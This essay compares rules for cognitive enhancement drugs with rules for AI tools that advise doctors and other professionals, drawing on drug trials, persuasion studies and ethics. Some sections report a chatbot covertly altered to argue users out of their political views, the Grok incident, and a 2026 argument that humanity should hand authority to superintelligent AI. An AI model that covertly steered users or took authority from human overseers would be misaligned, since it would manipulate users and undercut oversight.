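# Lessons from the governance of cognitive enhancement drugs for AI tools that augment human judgement

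## The drugs, the AI tools and the reason for comparing them

Cognitive enhancement means improving the thinking, memory, attention or wakefulness of someone who has no disorder that needs treatment. Healthy people have long taken prescription drugs for this purpose. Students were already using stimulants as "study drugs" in the 1930s, according to *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* (2026). Regulators, employers, schools and armed forces have since had to decide what to allow. Healthy people can now also get help with thinking from AI tools, which advise, draft, diagnose, forecast and criticise while the user makes the decision. People who write rules for these tools face several questions that others have already had to answer about the drugs, sometimes badly.

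### Methylphenidate, amphetamine and modafinil

Most of the argument about enhancement drugs concerns three of them. Methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, is a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. US regulators approved it in 1955. The official US label, Sandoz's *RITALIN (methylphenidate hydrochloride) tablets, for oral use, CII* (2025), warns of a high potential for abuse and misuse, which can lead to addiction.

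Amphetamine is an older stimulant. Researchers discovered in 1929 that it keeps people awake, doctors later prescribed it for narcolepsy, and soldiers took it in the Second World War (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025, *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*). In 1937 Charles Bradley noticed that it seemed to help children with behaviour problems, though doctors did not prescribe stimulants widely for that purpose until the 1970s. Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, is approved to treat ADHD and narcolepsy (Weinstein, *Mixed amphetamine salts*).

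Modafinil, first approved in the US in 1998, is newer than the two stimulants, and US law controls it less tightly. Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), the label for the branded version, limits its approved use to keeping adults awake when they are excessively sleepy because of narcolepsy, shift work disorder or obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. An indication is a condition for which regulators have approved a drug, and use for any other purpose is off-label. A lawyer whose doctor prescribes modafinil for long working days is using it off-label, whereas a student who takes a friend's Adderall is using it without a prescription.

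All three drugs raise the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the gaps between nerve cells. Normally a cell releases dopamine into the gap and transporter proteins pump it back. Methylphenidate blocks the transporters for dopamine and for noradrenaline, a related messenger that promotes alertness. Amphetamine probably blocks them too and makes cells release more of both messengers, according to the Adderall label published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The label also states that nobody knows how the drug relieves ADHD.

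Modafinil also blocks the dopamine pump, and it fails to keep awake mice engineered to lack that pump. Yet Cephalon has some reason to call the drug's mechanism unknown. In rats, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors cancels the wakefulness that amphetamine produces but not the wakefulness that modafinil produces. This difference has encouraged some large claims about safety, such as the claim in *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems* (Szabadi, 2025) that modafinil is devoid of addictive potential. That claim goes too far, because the label lists euphoric effects in people, and monkeys that had learned to dose themselves with cocaine also dosed themselves with modafinil.

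Raising dopamine and noradrenaline does not necessarily improve attention. Kay and colleagues compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not, using data from a US study of nearly 12,000 children aged 8 to 11. The scans differed in networks involved in wakefulness and reward, and the differences resembled those between children who slept longer and children who slept less. The attention networks showed no significant difference, although the sample gave a 95% chance of detecting one. The study did not assign children to take stimulants, so something else about them could explain the pattern, but the team found the same main changes in five healthy adults scanned with and without methylphenidate. This evidence suggests that stimulants make people more awake and more willing to persist. Among the children, taking a stimulant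 was associated with better grades or test scores only in those who had ADHD or slept too little.

Students are the best-known group who take the drugs without a diagnosis, partly because researchers have mostly studied students. Most of those in US colleges say they take them to concentrate, work efficiently and study for longer, and only a few mention recreation (Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues, 2015, *The impact of neuroscience on society*). Military pilots have taken them on long missions. According to figures collected in *Neuroenhancement* (Erler and Forlini, 2020), 8.9% of a sample of German surgeons had at some time used a prescription or illegal stimulant for enhancement, as had 19% of a sample of people working in economics. Estimates for healthy people range from 2% to 45.6% across countries, according to *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* (2026). Much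 of that spread arises because the surveys differ in the people they ask, the drugs they count and the period they cover.

### AI augmentation and delegation

AI augmentation is the use of an AI tool that advises, drafts, diagnoses, forecasts or criticises while a person still makes the decision. A doctor, for example, might enter a patient's symptoms and test results into a diagnostic assistant, get back a list of possible diseases, and order another test, perhaps for a disease they had not considered, before choosing a treatment. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) counts such systems as an existing form of what it calls intellectual augmentation. An analyst might ask a forecasting tool how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates by spring, compare the tool's figure and reasoning with their own estimate, and sign a forecast that differs from both. A student stuck on an equation might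 ask an AI tutor for a hint, learn that the mistake is in the third line, and work out the rest alone.

Delegation means letting the AI system make the decision itself. Erler and Müller give the example of Theodore, who wants his retirement savings to grow, does not want to learn how to invest, and leaves most of the choices to a financial adviser, human or artificial. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, gives a starker example. In March 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in four games out of five. An employee of DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, placed the stones for the program where it recommended and made no decisions about the game. Nyholm asks whether that employee had in effect acquired the ability to beat Lee.

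Official procedures don't reliably show whether a tool is augmenting a person's judgement or replacing it. A doctor who approves every suggested diagnosis without reading it is officially making the decision but has in fact delegated it. The same product can also serve either purpose. In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a synthesis of a research workshop in Yokohama, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) start from the point that generative AI greatly widens what people can automate, and ask what opportunities remain for it to augment their thinking.

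### Therapy and enhancement

A therapy restores or maintains health, whereas an enhancement, on Erler and Müller's definition, improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what counts as normal or gives them a capability that normal people lack.

The pill may be identical in both cases. Methylphenidate acts mainly on the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and Sahakian and colleagues report no apparent difference in mechanism between patients with ADHD and healthy volunteers. The classification therefore depends on the condition of the person who takes the drug, and diagnostic criteria can change. Of the children in Kay and colleagues' data who took a stimulant on the morning of their scan, 20.7% met a strict set of criteria for ADHD and 76.2% met a looser set.

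Some interventions both treat and enhance, and Erler and Müller call these therapeutic enhancements. A COVID-19 vaccine protects health by giving people an immunity that humans don't normally have. A brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, can let a paralysed patient operate a tablet by thought, which restores an ordinary ability through a power that nobody has by nature. Sahakian and colleagues add two awkward cases involving drugs: a jet-lagged traveller who wants to feel alert again, and an elderly worker who wants to perform as well as in their twenties. Neither is ill, but both are trying to recover a state they used to enjoy.

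The distinction between treatment and enhancement is harder to apply to AI tools, because nobody needs a diagnosis to use a chatbot. There is also some doubt about whether a tool that replaces its user's thinking, as a calculator replaces mental arithmetic, enhances the user at all.

### Orders, conditions and competition

Writers on enhancement use "coercion" for several quite different situations, and a rule that deals with one of them can miss the others entirely.

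Direct coercion is an order to use an enhancer, such as a commander's order that a pilot take amphetamine before a night mission. Erler and Müller give the example of an employer who requires staff to wear headsets that record their brain activity, in order to monitor and improve their concentration. AI software can then interpret the recordings.

Conditional pressure means making a job, promotion, grade or place depend on using an enhancer. A hospital might offer a night post only to surgeons who agree to take modafinil, or a consultancy might promote only those who draft their reports with an AI assistant. Candidates can refuse, but they then miss out on the post or promotion. In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, an essay on technologies that reshape experience, Fekete (2026) says that regulators can address the problem of employers making enhancement a condition of employment without dictating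 what sort of mind anyone should have.

Competitive pressure is the push to use an enhancer because rivals use it, or are thought to, without anyone requiring it. Suppose a student would rather not take Adderall but believes that half the class does, and the teacher grades on a curve, or an analyst's colleagues produce twice as many reports now that they draft with AI. In neither case has anyone given an order that a regulator could forbid. The student is under pressure even if the belief about the class is false.

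### How the debate reached AI

The modern debate took shape in the early 2000s. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics published *Beyond Therapy*, a wary report on using medicine to improve the healthy. A year later the neuroscientist Martha Farah and colleagues set out the ethical questions the drugs raised, including coercion. The journal *Nature* brought the subject to a wider public in 2008 with a poll and an article. The poll, of 1,400 people from 60 countries, found that 20% had used a prescription drug for enhancement. The article, by the law professor Henry Greely and colleagues, supported responsible use by healthy adults and described the drugs as one more way in which "our uniquely innovative species tries to improve itself". Other writers think the drugs differ enough from education or exercise to need their own rules. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the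 new neurorights' pioneering legislation* (2023), which discusses Chile's attempt to protect the brain and mind by law, found the question still unsettled.

AI entered this literature as a source of advice. In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser, software that would work out what a person's own values imply, and John Danaher examined the fear that people who delegate their thinking to AI assistants will lose the ability to do it themselves. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Nyholm asked whether a student or professor who writes with such a tool is an enhanced writer. By 2026, *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* listed AI-driven devices beside Ritalin and modafinil as means of cognitive enhancement. Fekete suggested that people might have to enlarge their own capacities, even if they have misgivings,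 if that is the only way to benefit from machine intelligence and still decide what it is used for.

People who write rules for AI look to the drugs for more practical reasons. Both kinds of aid promise better thinking to people who are not ill, and both spread before anyone had measured the benefits properly. Some eighty years after the first study drugs, Sahakian and colleagues still described knowledge of their effects in healthy people as limited, especially for long-term use. Research on AI moved faster, but much of the early work measured output. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (2025) cites gains in professional writing, customer support and consulting. The paper is only a plan for an experiment on how hard students think when they use such tools, and it appeared more than two years after ChatGPT. Both the drugs and the tools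 can also become hard to refuse once classmates, colleagues or competing firms use them.

Unlike software, though, a pill alters the chemistry of the brain, so a rule-maker must first decide how far the experience with drugs applies to AI tools. The rule-maker then needs evidence on what trials found when healthy people took the drugs, and on whether AI tools improve their users' judgement. Whether or not they do, the rule-maker will want to know how many people use them and how many feel pushed to, and must judge whether competition among users justifies a rule. Any rule must also define the category of products it covers. Drug regulators based their categories on the line between treatment and enhancement, while the category of an AI tool depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker claims for it. These decisions make it easier to settle what an employer may require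 or forbid, and what a school may allow in coursework and examinations.

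## Checking where the comparison holds and where it fails

Rules for cognitive enhancement drugs depend on facts about those drugs. Doctors control access to modafinil because it can harm the person who takes it, and regulators can approve it based on past trials because future tablets will contain the same molecule. Before applying such a rule to AI tools, a policymaker has to check whether the fact behind it is also true of those tools.

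Suppose a doctor is nine hours into a night shift and struggling to concentrate. The hospital could offer a modafinil tablet or an AI diagnostic assistant. There is some evidence for the tablet. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu, 2014) cites a review that found clear benefits for memory and planning in sleep-deprived people, and much less consistent results in rested people. Even if the assistant also helps, there are six reasons the hospital would need different rules for each.

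### A drug acts inside the body

Modafinil can cause headaches, palpitations and insomnia, and insomnia is a real problem for someone who has to sleep at nine in the morning. Maslen and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency advised against prescribing it for shift-work sleep disorder because its risks included serious skin reactions, psychosis and heart problems. US regulators still allow that use. The regulators therefore disagree about whether the risk is worth taking even for people with a diagnosed disorder, and this doctor may just be tired. Ordering the doctor to take the tablet would impose that risk and override their right to decide what enters their body.

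Erler and Müller argue that compelling people to use a device is less obviously wrong when it stays outside the body. Employers already make staff attend training meant to improve their work, and most people accept this, so ordering staff to wear a headset that monitors concentration might be no worse. The argument looks stronger still for an AI diagnostic assistant, which doesn't touch the doctor.

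One reply appeals to privacy, since a headset collects data about the wearer's brain. Erler and Müller doubt that privacy rules out measuring attention, because a teacher may properly notice that a pupil is distracted and say so. They worry more about how it feels to work under constant surveillance. Another reply appeals to cognitive liberty. Erler and Müller describe this as freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes, while Fekete describes it as the freedom to seek mental alteration and to refuse it. Whether compulsory monitoring violates cognitive liberty depends on how far that liberty extends. Perhaps it includes a right for workers to let their minds wander when they are bored.

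Cognitive liberty gives the doctor good grounds for refusing modafinil, but much weaker grounds for refusing to read a list of suggested diagnoses, which influences thinking roughly as a colleague or a textbook does. Privacy is the better objection to the assistant, because the software could log every suggestion the doctor rejected and how long each decision took, and a manager could read the log.

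The hospital therefore has little reason to copy the health checks that a careful prescriber makes before giving someone modafinil. But it needs limits on what managers may do with the data, and it needs evidence that the assistant is safe, because the assistant's mistakes can harm patients. Erler and Müller warn that a health adviser may be less reliable for ethnic minorities if its developers trained it on too little data from them.

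### A tool may do the task for its user

If modafinil works, it changes the doctor, who is then more wakeful when examining patients, reading scans and talking to relatives. A calculator, by contrast, does the multiplication for its users without making them better at mathematics. Erler and Müller suspect that many AI advisers will resemble the calculator, so they use the wider term "intellectual augmentation", which covers better decisions and performance whether or not the person's own functioning has changed.

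Defenders of the extended mind thesis reject the contrast. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in 1998, using a story that *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. *Situated Psychology* quotes their more general parity principle, which holds that if we would call a process cognitive when it is "done in the head", we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside. *Extended mathematical cognition* explains how the argument covers calculators. Defenders hold that once a person uses a calculator seamlessly, its computations are as essential to their thinking as those in the brain. On this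 view the calculator does improve the user's mathematics, because it has become part of the user.

Many researchers reject the extended mind thesis. Those who favour "embedded" cognition, a rival view that *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes, deny that anything in a thinker's surroundings literally becomes part of the mind. A hospital doesn't have to settle this dispute, because AI tools fit the thesis badly anyway. Clark requires that the resource be reliably available, its information easy to reach, and the user willing to accept that information more or less automatically. Otto, who relies on a notebook in Clark's example, doesn't check what it says. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people should check what a language model tells them, so someone who uses one well is only consulting it. A doctor who met Clark's conditions would accept the tool's suggestions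 without thinking about them, which is the behaviour the hospital has most reason to fear.

This difference affects what a regulator should test. A drug trial can measure how people perform on the drug, but a trial of the assistant has to measure how the doctor performs with it and then without it, since good joint results could come from an assistant that does nearly all the work.

### A dose wears off, but reliance can build up

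Ritalin reaches its peak level in the blood in just under two hours, Adderall in about three and modafinil in two to four (Gordon and Dunn, 2021, *Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement and Cheapened Achievement*). A doctor who takes one tablet on Tuesday night knows as much medicine on Friday as she did before taking it. Rules about occasional use can therefore specify doses and hours.

Regular use carries a risk of dependence, because the brain adapts to stimulants by producing less of its own chemical messengers and fewer receptors for them. Users then need more of the drug for the same effect and feel low and drowsy without it. Gordon and Dunn build a dilemma on this, starting from the complaint that drugs diminish achievement. If two people write equally good autobiographies, one on coffee and willpower and the other on a daily drug that sharpens focus and memory, many people would give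 the second writer less credit. A promising answer is that the second writer still deserves the credit if the drug has become integrated into the way they think. Philosophers disagree about whether integration requires users to understand why the aid is reliable, to be alert to ways it could fail, or to use it without scrutinising it, but they all accept that it takes time. So people who take a drug regularly enough to integrate it risk dependence, while those who take it occasionally avoid dependence but can't claim full credit for what they achieve.

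The number of users who face that risk is uncertain. Maslen and colleagues cite an estimate that almost one in twenty people who use prescription stimulants non-medically meet the criteria for dependence or abuse. That estimate covers both occasional and daily users, so the rate is presumably higher among the regular users whom the dilemma concerns. Doctors generally worry less about modafinil.

Gordon and Dunn think implants and brain-computer interfaces might avoid this dilemma, because dependence results from the chemistry of present drugs and isn't essential to enhancement. An AI assistant avoids that chemistry too, but the dilemma remains. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists dependency among the risks of such tools, along with atrophy of the ability they extend. The doctor would need months to learn where the assistant tends to go wrong, and might work out fewer diagnoses unaided during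 that time. Only trials can establish how much skill people lose.

Losing some skills may not matter. Erler and Müller see nothing wrong with leaving one's investment skills undeveloped, but they make an exception for moral reasoning, because someone who can only repeat an adviser's reasons has failed to develop an important part of themselves. Diagnosis deserves an exception on practical grounds, because patients still need a competent doctor when the software fails. The design of AI tools could help users develop these skills. Erler and Müller are drawn to a proposal for a "Socratic" moral adviser that prompts users to reach sounder opinions themselves. A diagnostic assistant might similarly ask for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing its suggestions.

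Limiting use per shift makes sense for modafinil but would do little about a loss of skill that builds up over years. Testing from time to time how well doctors diagnose without the AI assistant would be more useful.

### An AI tool can steer its user

Modafinil keeps a doctor awake whichever diagnosis they favour, whereas the assistant recommends a diagnosis. Erler and Müller note that a company could program an adviser to nudge people towards choices that benefit it or its business partners. An assistant might, for example, favour a test that the vendor's partner sells. How much this would matter depends on how easily AI sways people, and two large studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about that.

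*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but a gap of 4.1 points remained. The gap closed only when the team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

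The advantage seems to come from making more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

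Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion that users had not agreed to. They built a chatbot, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), with a confidence interval that extended down to zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion would shift support by about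 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

Both studies found AI very persuasive when people were already talking about the subject. Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the argument. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

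The night-shift doctor would lose part of this protection. A doctor opens a diagnostic assistant for advice on the same decision that a dishonest vendor would want to influence, so every consultation would give the vendor a chance to do so. But the doctor can use professional knowledge to judge the advice, and neither study tested experts using a tool in their own field. The percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate for diagnosis, though a slanted assistant could plausibly change some decisions.

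Drug law controls what a maker may claim about a drug on its label and in advertisements. Rules for an AI assistant also have to cover the advice itself and whoever pays to influence it. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that compare a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time, since covert persuasion must appear in what the chatbot writes. Erler and Müller raise the option of certifying AI advisers, as some professions certify human ones.

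### A molecule stays the same, but companies update models

Methylphenidate is chemically the same substance that US regulators approved in 1955, so seventy years of research on it, however patchy, is cumulative. Regulators may still change their minds about a drug, as the European Medicines Agency did about modafinil, but they do so because they have learned more about the same substance.

A company can change an AI tool overnight by replacing the model or rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That change was hard for users to miss, but subtler ones are harder to spot. In the same team's experiment, the covert persuasion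 consisted of one undisclosed change to a chatbot's instructions. People who received the altered version used and trusted it about as much as the control group did during the eight weeks, although they rated it as slightly more biased and were less keen to continue using it after the study.

This indirect evidence doesn't show how often an update makes a diagnostic tool worse, but it does suggest that a hospital can't count on its doctors to notice when one does. Suppose a doctor has learned that the tool suggests blood clots in the lung too readily, and now discounts that suggestion. If the vendor fixes the fault without telling anyone, the doctor will go on discounting what is now good advice.

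A single approval before sale, the core of drug regulation, would therefore protect patients less well here. The hospital could require the vendor to announce each change, and could test the new version on old cases with known diagnoses before any doctor relies on it. Monitoring after approval is the part of drug regulation worth copying, and AI tools probably need more of it than drugs do.

### AI may come to outperform the person it advises

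Modafinil can at best make a tired doctor perform as if rested, but the AI assistant isn't limited to what a rested doctor can do. In the first two persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, none of the 275 individuals compared with AI had an estimated effect above the AI average. If something similar became true of diagnosis, the hospital would have to ask whether to delegate the decision to the assistant rather than leave it with the doctor.

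In November 2026, AI companies argued about a much larger version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this with self-driving cars, which they say should lead people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They add that once AI has proved better than people at work such as curing disease or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep humans in charge of it. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many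 cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide less well.

Critics told Axios that this is a slippery slope towards forfeiting free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

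Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the issue with autocracy, where faster decisions might be possible but would not justify giving up self-determination. He said Axios's report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), he also accused rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed this criticism. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

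The two sides are closer than they appear in the headlines, as Castro also noticed, but neither has settled what the hospital should do. Diagnosing one patient is a life-critical task, so Amodei's distinction appears to permit delegating it. Wang and Altman were talking about the future of society, which leaves room for software to diagnose a patient at four in the morning. But if every hospital delegated diagnosis, software would hold much of the authority in medicine without anyone having voted for it, and few doctors might still be able to tell when it was wrong.

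The hospital can at least insist on the kind of evidence the self-driving argument relies on, and compare the assistant alone, the doctor alone and the two together on the same cases. If the assistant alone did best, the hospital would have to decide whether the doctor may overrule it, and who answers to the patient's family when the final diagnosis is wrong. Modafinil raised neither question, because a doctor who took it still had to make the diagnosis.

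## Testing whether a drug improves thinking

A hospital deciding whether to offer modafinil to tired doctors first needs to know whether the drug works, and a university worried about Adderall needs to know whether it helps the students who take it. Trials on healthy volunteers give a fairly clear answer for short laboratory tests. Researchers know much less about how the drugs affect real work, which is what most users want help with.

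### How a placebo-controlled trial works

Researchers recruit healthy volunteers, excluding anyone with a psychiatric disorder or a heart condition, and randomly assign each one to take either the drug or a placebo, a capsule that looks the same but contains nothing active. In a double-blind trial, neither the volunteers nor the staff who test them know which capsule anyone took. Everyone does the same tests once the drug is near its peak in the blood. With random assignment and blinding, talent and expectations should be about equal in the two groups, so a large enough gap in scores probably comes from the drug.

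Many trials use a crossover design, in which each volunteer takes the drug on one day and a placebo on another, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between individuals, so researchers need fewer volunteers.

Even a careful trial can miss a real benefit. If a memory test has 15 words and most students remember 14 of them without the drug, the drug can barely raise their scores, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Small samples can also hide a benefit. Weyandt, White and colleagues (2018), in *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall*, tested 13 students and calculated that they had only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect.

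A trial can also find a benefit that matters little outside the laboratory. In one of Weyandt and colleagues' tests, students watched letters appear on a screen and pressed the spacebar for every letter except X, through 360 rounds. This task measures sustained attention, but a student revising for an exam also has to choose what to study. Most trials give a single dose, so they can't show whether the benefit fades as the brain adapts, or whether a sleepless night afterwards cancels it.

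### Small average gains on laboratory tests

Pooling many small trials in a meta-analysis gives a more reliable average than any single trial. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of people who were not sleep-deprived. To combine a memory test scored in words recalled with a reaction test scored in milliseconds, they used the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the average score on the drug minus the average score on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

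| Drug | Studies | Overall SMD (95% confidence interval) | Abilities that improved significantly (SMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Memory updating (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

Memory updating means replacing what one holds in mind as new information arrives. Inhibitory control means suppressing an automatic response. D-amphetamine is the main form of amphetamine in Adderall.

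If scores follow the usual bell curve, an SMD converts into a percentile. Modafinil's effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate's overall effect of 0.21 would move them to the 58th, and its best result, on recall, to the 67th. If the same effects carried over to an examination with an average mark of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, modafinil would add 1.2 marks and methylphenidate 2.1.

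Some of the results depend on which studies Roberts and colleagues included. Methylphenidate's effect on inhibitory control stopped being significant when they left out any one of four studies, and modafinil's effect on memory updating was also sensitive to the choice of studies. The methylphenidate results for recall and sustained attention held up. An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, also supports the recall result, with an effect of 0.45 on memory tested after a delay.

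D-amphetamine has the same overall estimated effect as methylphenidate, but results vary so much between trials that its true effect could be zero or fairly large. Roberts and colleagues conclude that researchers can probably rule the drug out as an enhancer, which goes further than their analysis allows. They also tested whether each drug's overall effect was small enough to dismiss, meaning no bigger than 0.2 in either direction. Modafinil's effect just met that standard, but d-amphetamine's did not. Modafinil therefore probably has a small effect, while the effect of d-amphetamine remains uncertain.

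The true averages may be lower than these figures. Roberts and colleagues could not get usable data for 22 published papers, many of which reported no effect. They also made choices that should have favoured the drugs, using the highest dose in each study, the hardest version of each task and the testing time closest to the drug's peak. But the highest dose isn't necessarily the best one, since some researchers think that performance improves as dopamine and noradrenaline rise to a certain level and then gets worse.

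An enhancement drug should also work better than coffee, or there is little reason to take its extra risks. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, divided 48 healthy men into three groups of 16, which received 20 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil or 200 mg of caffeine. Each man took a placebo on another day. The men on methylphenidate felt less tired, and a day later they remembered about 21 words from a list of 72, compared with 14 on placebo. Caffeine cut the average reaction time in an attention test from 403 to 390 milliseconds. Modafinil produced no significant change on any test.

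Groups of 16 are too small to rule out modest effects, so this does not prove that coffee beats modafinil. Repantis and colleagues argue that a trial this small is still informative, because healthy users aren't trying to relieve debilitating symptoms, so an enhancer should have at least a moderate effect to justify its risks. By that standard, there is a case for using methylphenidate to improve delayed recall, and a weaker case for using it to improve anything else.

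### Harder problems

A supporter of modafinil could object that these tests are too easy to show its effects. Battleday and Brem (2015) reviewed the drug more favourably in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*. They concluded that it probably improves executive function (planning, switching between tasks and controlling one's own thinking), and that the improvement was more consistent on complex tasks. They found the evidence on attention and learning less convincing.

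A later meta-analysis weakens that reading. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 single-dose trials and reports an average effect of 0.10, about the same as Roberts and colleagues found. Executive function improved no more than attention, memory or processing speed. The point about complexity remains open, because an average over mostly short tests can hide a benefit that appears only on difficult ones. Two trials that used difficult tasks provide more direct evidence.

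*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg, a tent weighs 6 kg and is worth 13 points, and two packs of food each weigh 5 kg and are worth 10 points. Someone who starts with the item worth the most per kilogram will pack the tent, and then nothing else fits. The two packs of food together are worth 20 points. The study's problems had 10 or 12 items, and no simple rule solves them all.

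Forty people aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, with the order randomized across sessions. They waited 90 minutes and then attempted eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. A screen showed the running weight and value so they didn't have to do the arithmetic.

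Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of the knapsacks they submitted fell slightly on the drugs, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo, and they moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt. D-amphetamine added about seven moves. The increases in time and moves on modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant.

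Bowman and colleagues then measured the quality of effort as the value gained per move, which fell on all three drugs. People's first full knapsack on the drugs also shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that they were searching less systematically. They had plenty of time to correct a poor start, since the four-minute limit affected only about 1% of attempts.

The averages also hide a reversal, in which people whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to be worse than average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. The correlations were −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for d-amphetamine. Luck alone would bring someone who did unusually well one day back towards the average on another, not below it. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made good strategists more erratic, while weaker ones gained from trying for longer. That is plausible,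 but it depends on statistical estimates from 40 people who took each drug once, and another team should repeat the trial before anyone bases a rule on it.

The participants also took four standard laboratory tests, including tests of spatial working memory and reaction time. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how a drug would affect someone's performance on the knapsack problems. This makes it harder to infer from Roberts and colleagues' averages how a drug would affect a stockbroker or an engineer.

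Drugs can also be tested on an activity that people already do, such as chess. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which 39 male players each took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine and placebo on different days. On each day they played twenty 15-minute games against a computer program set to their own strength. All three drugs made the players think for longer, and they lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved their results.

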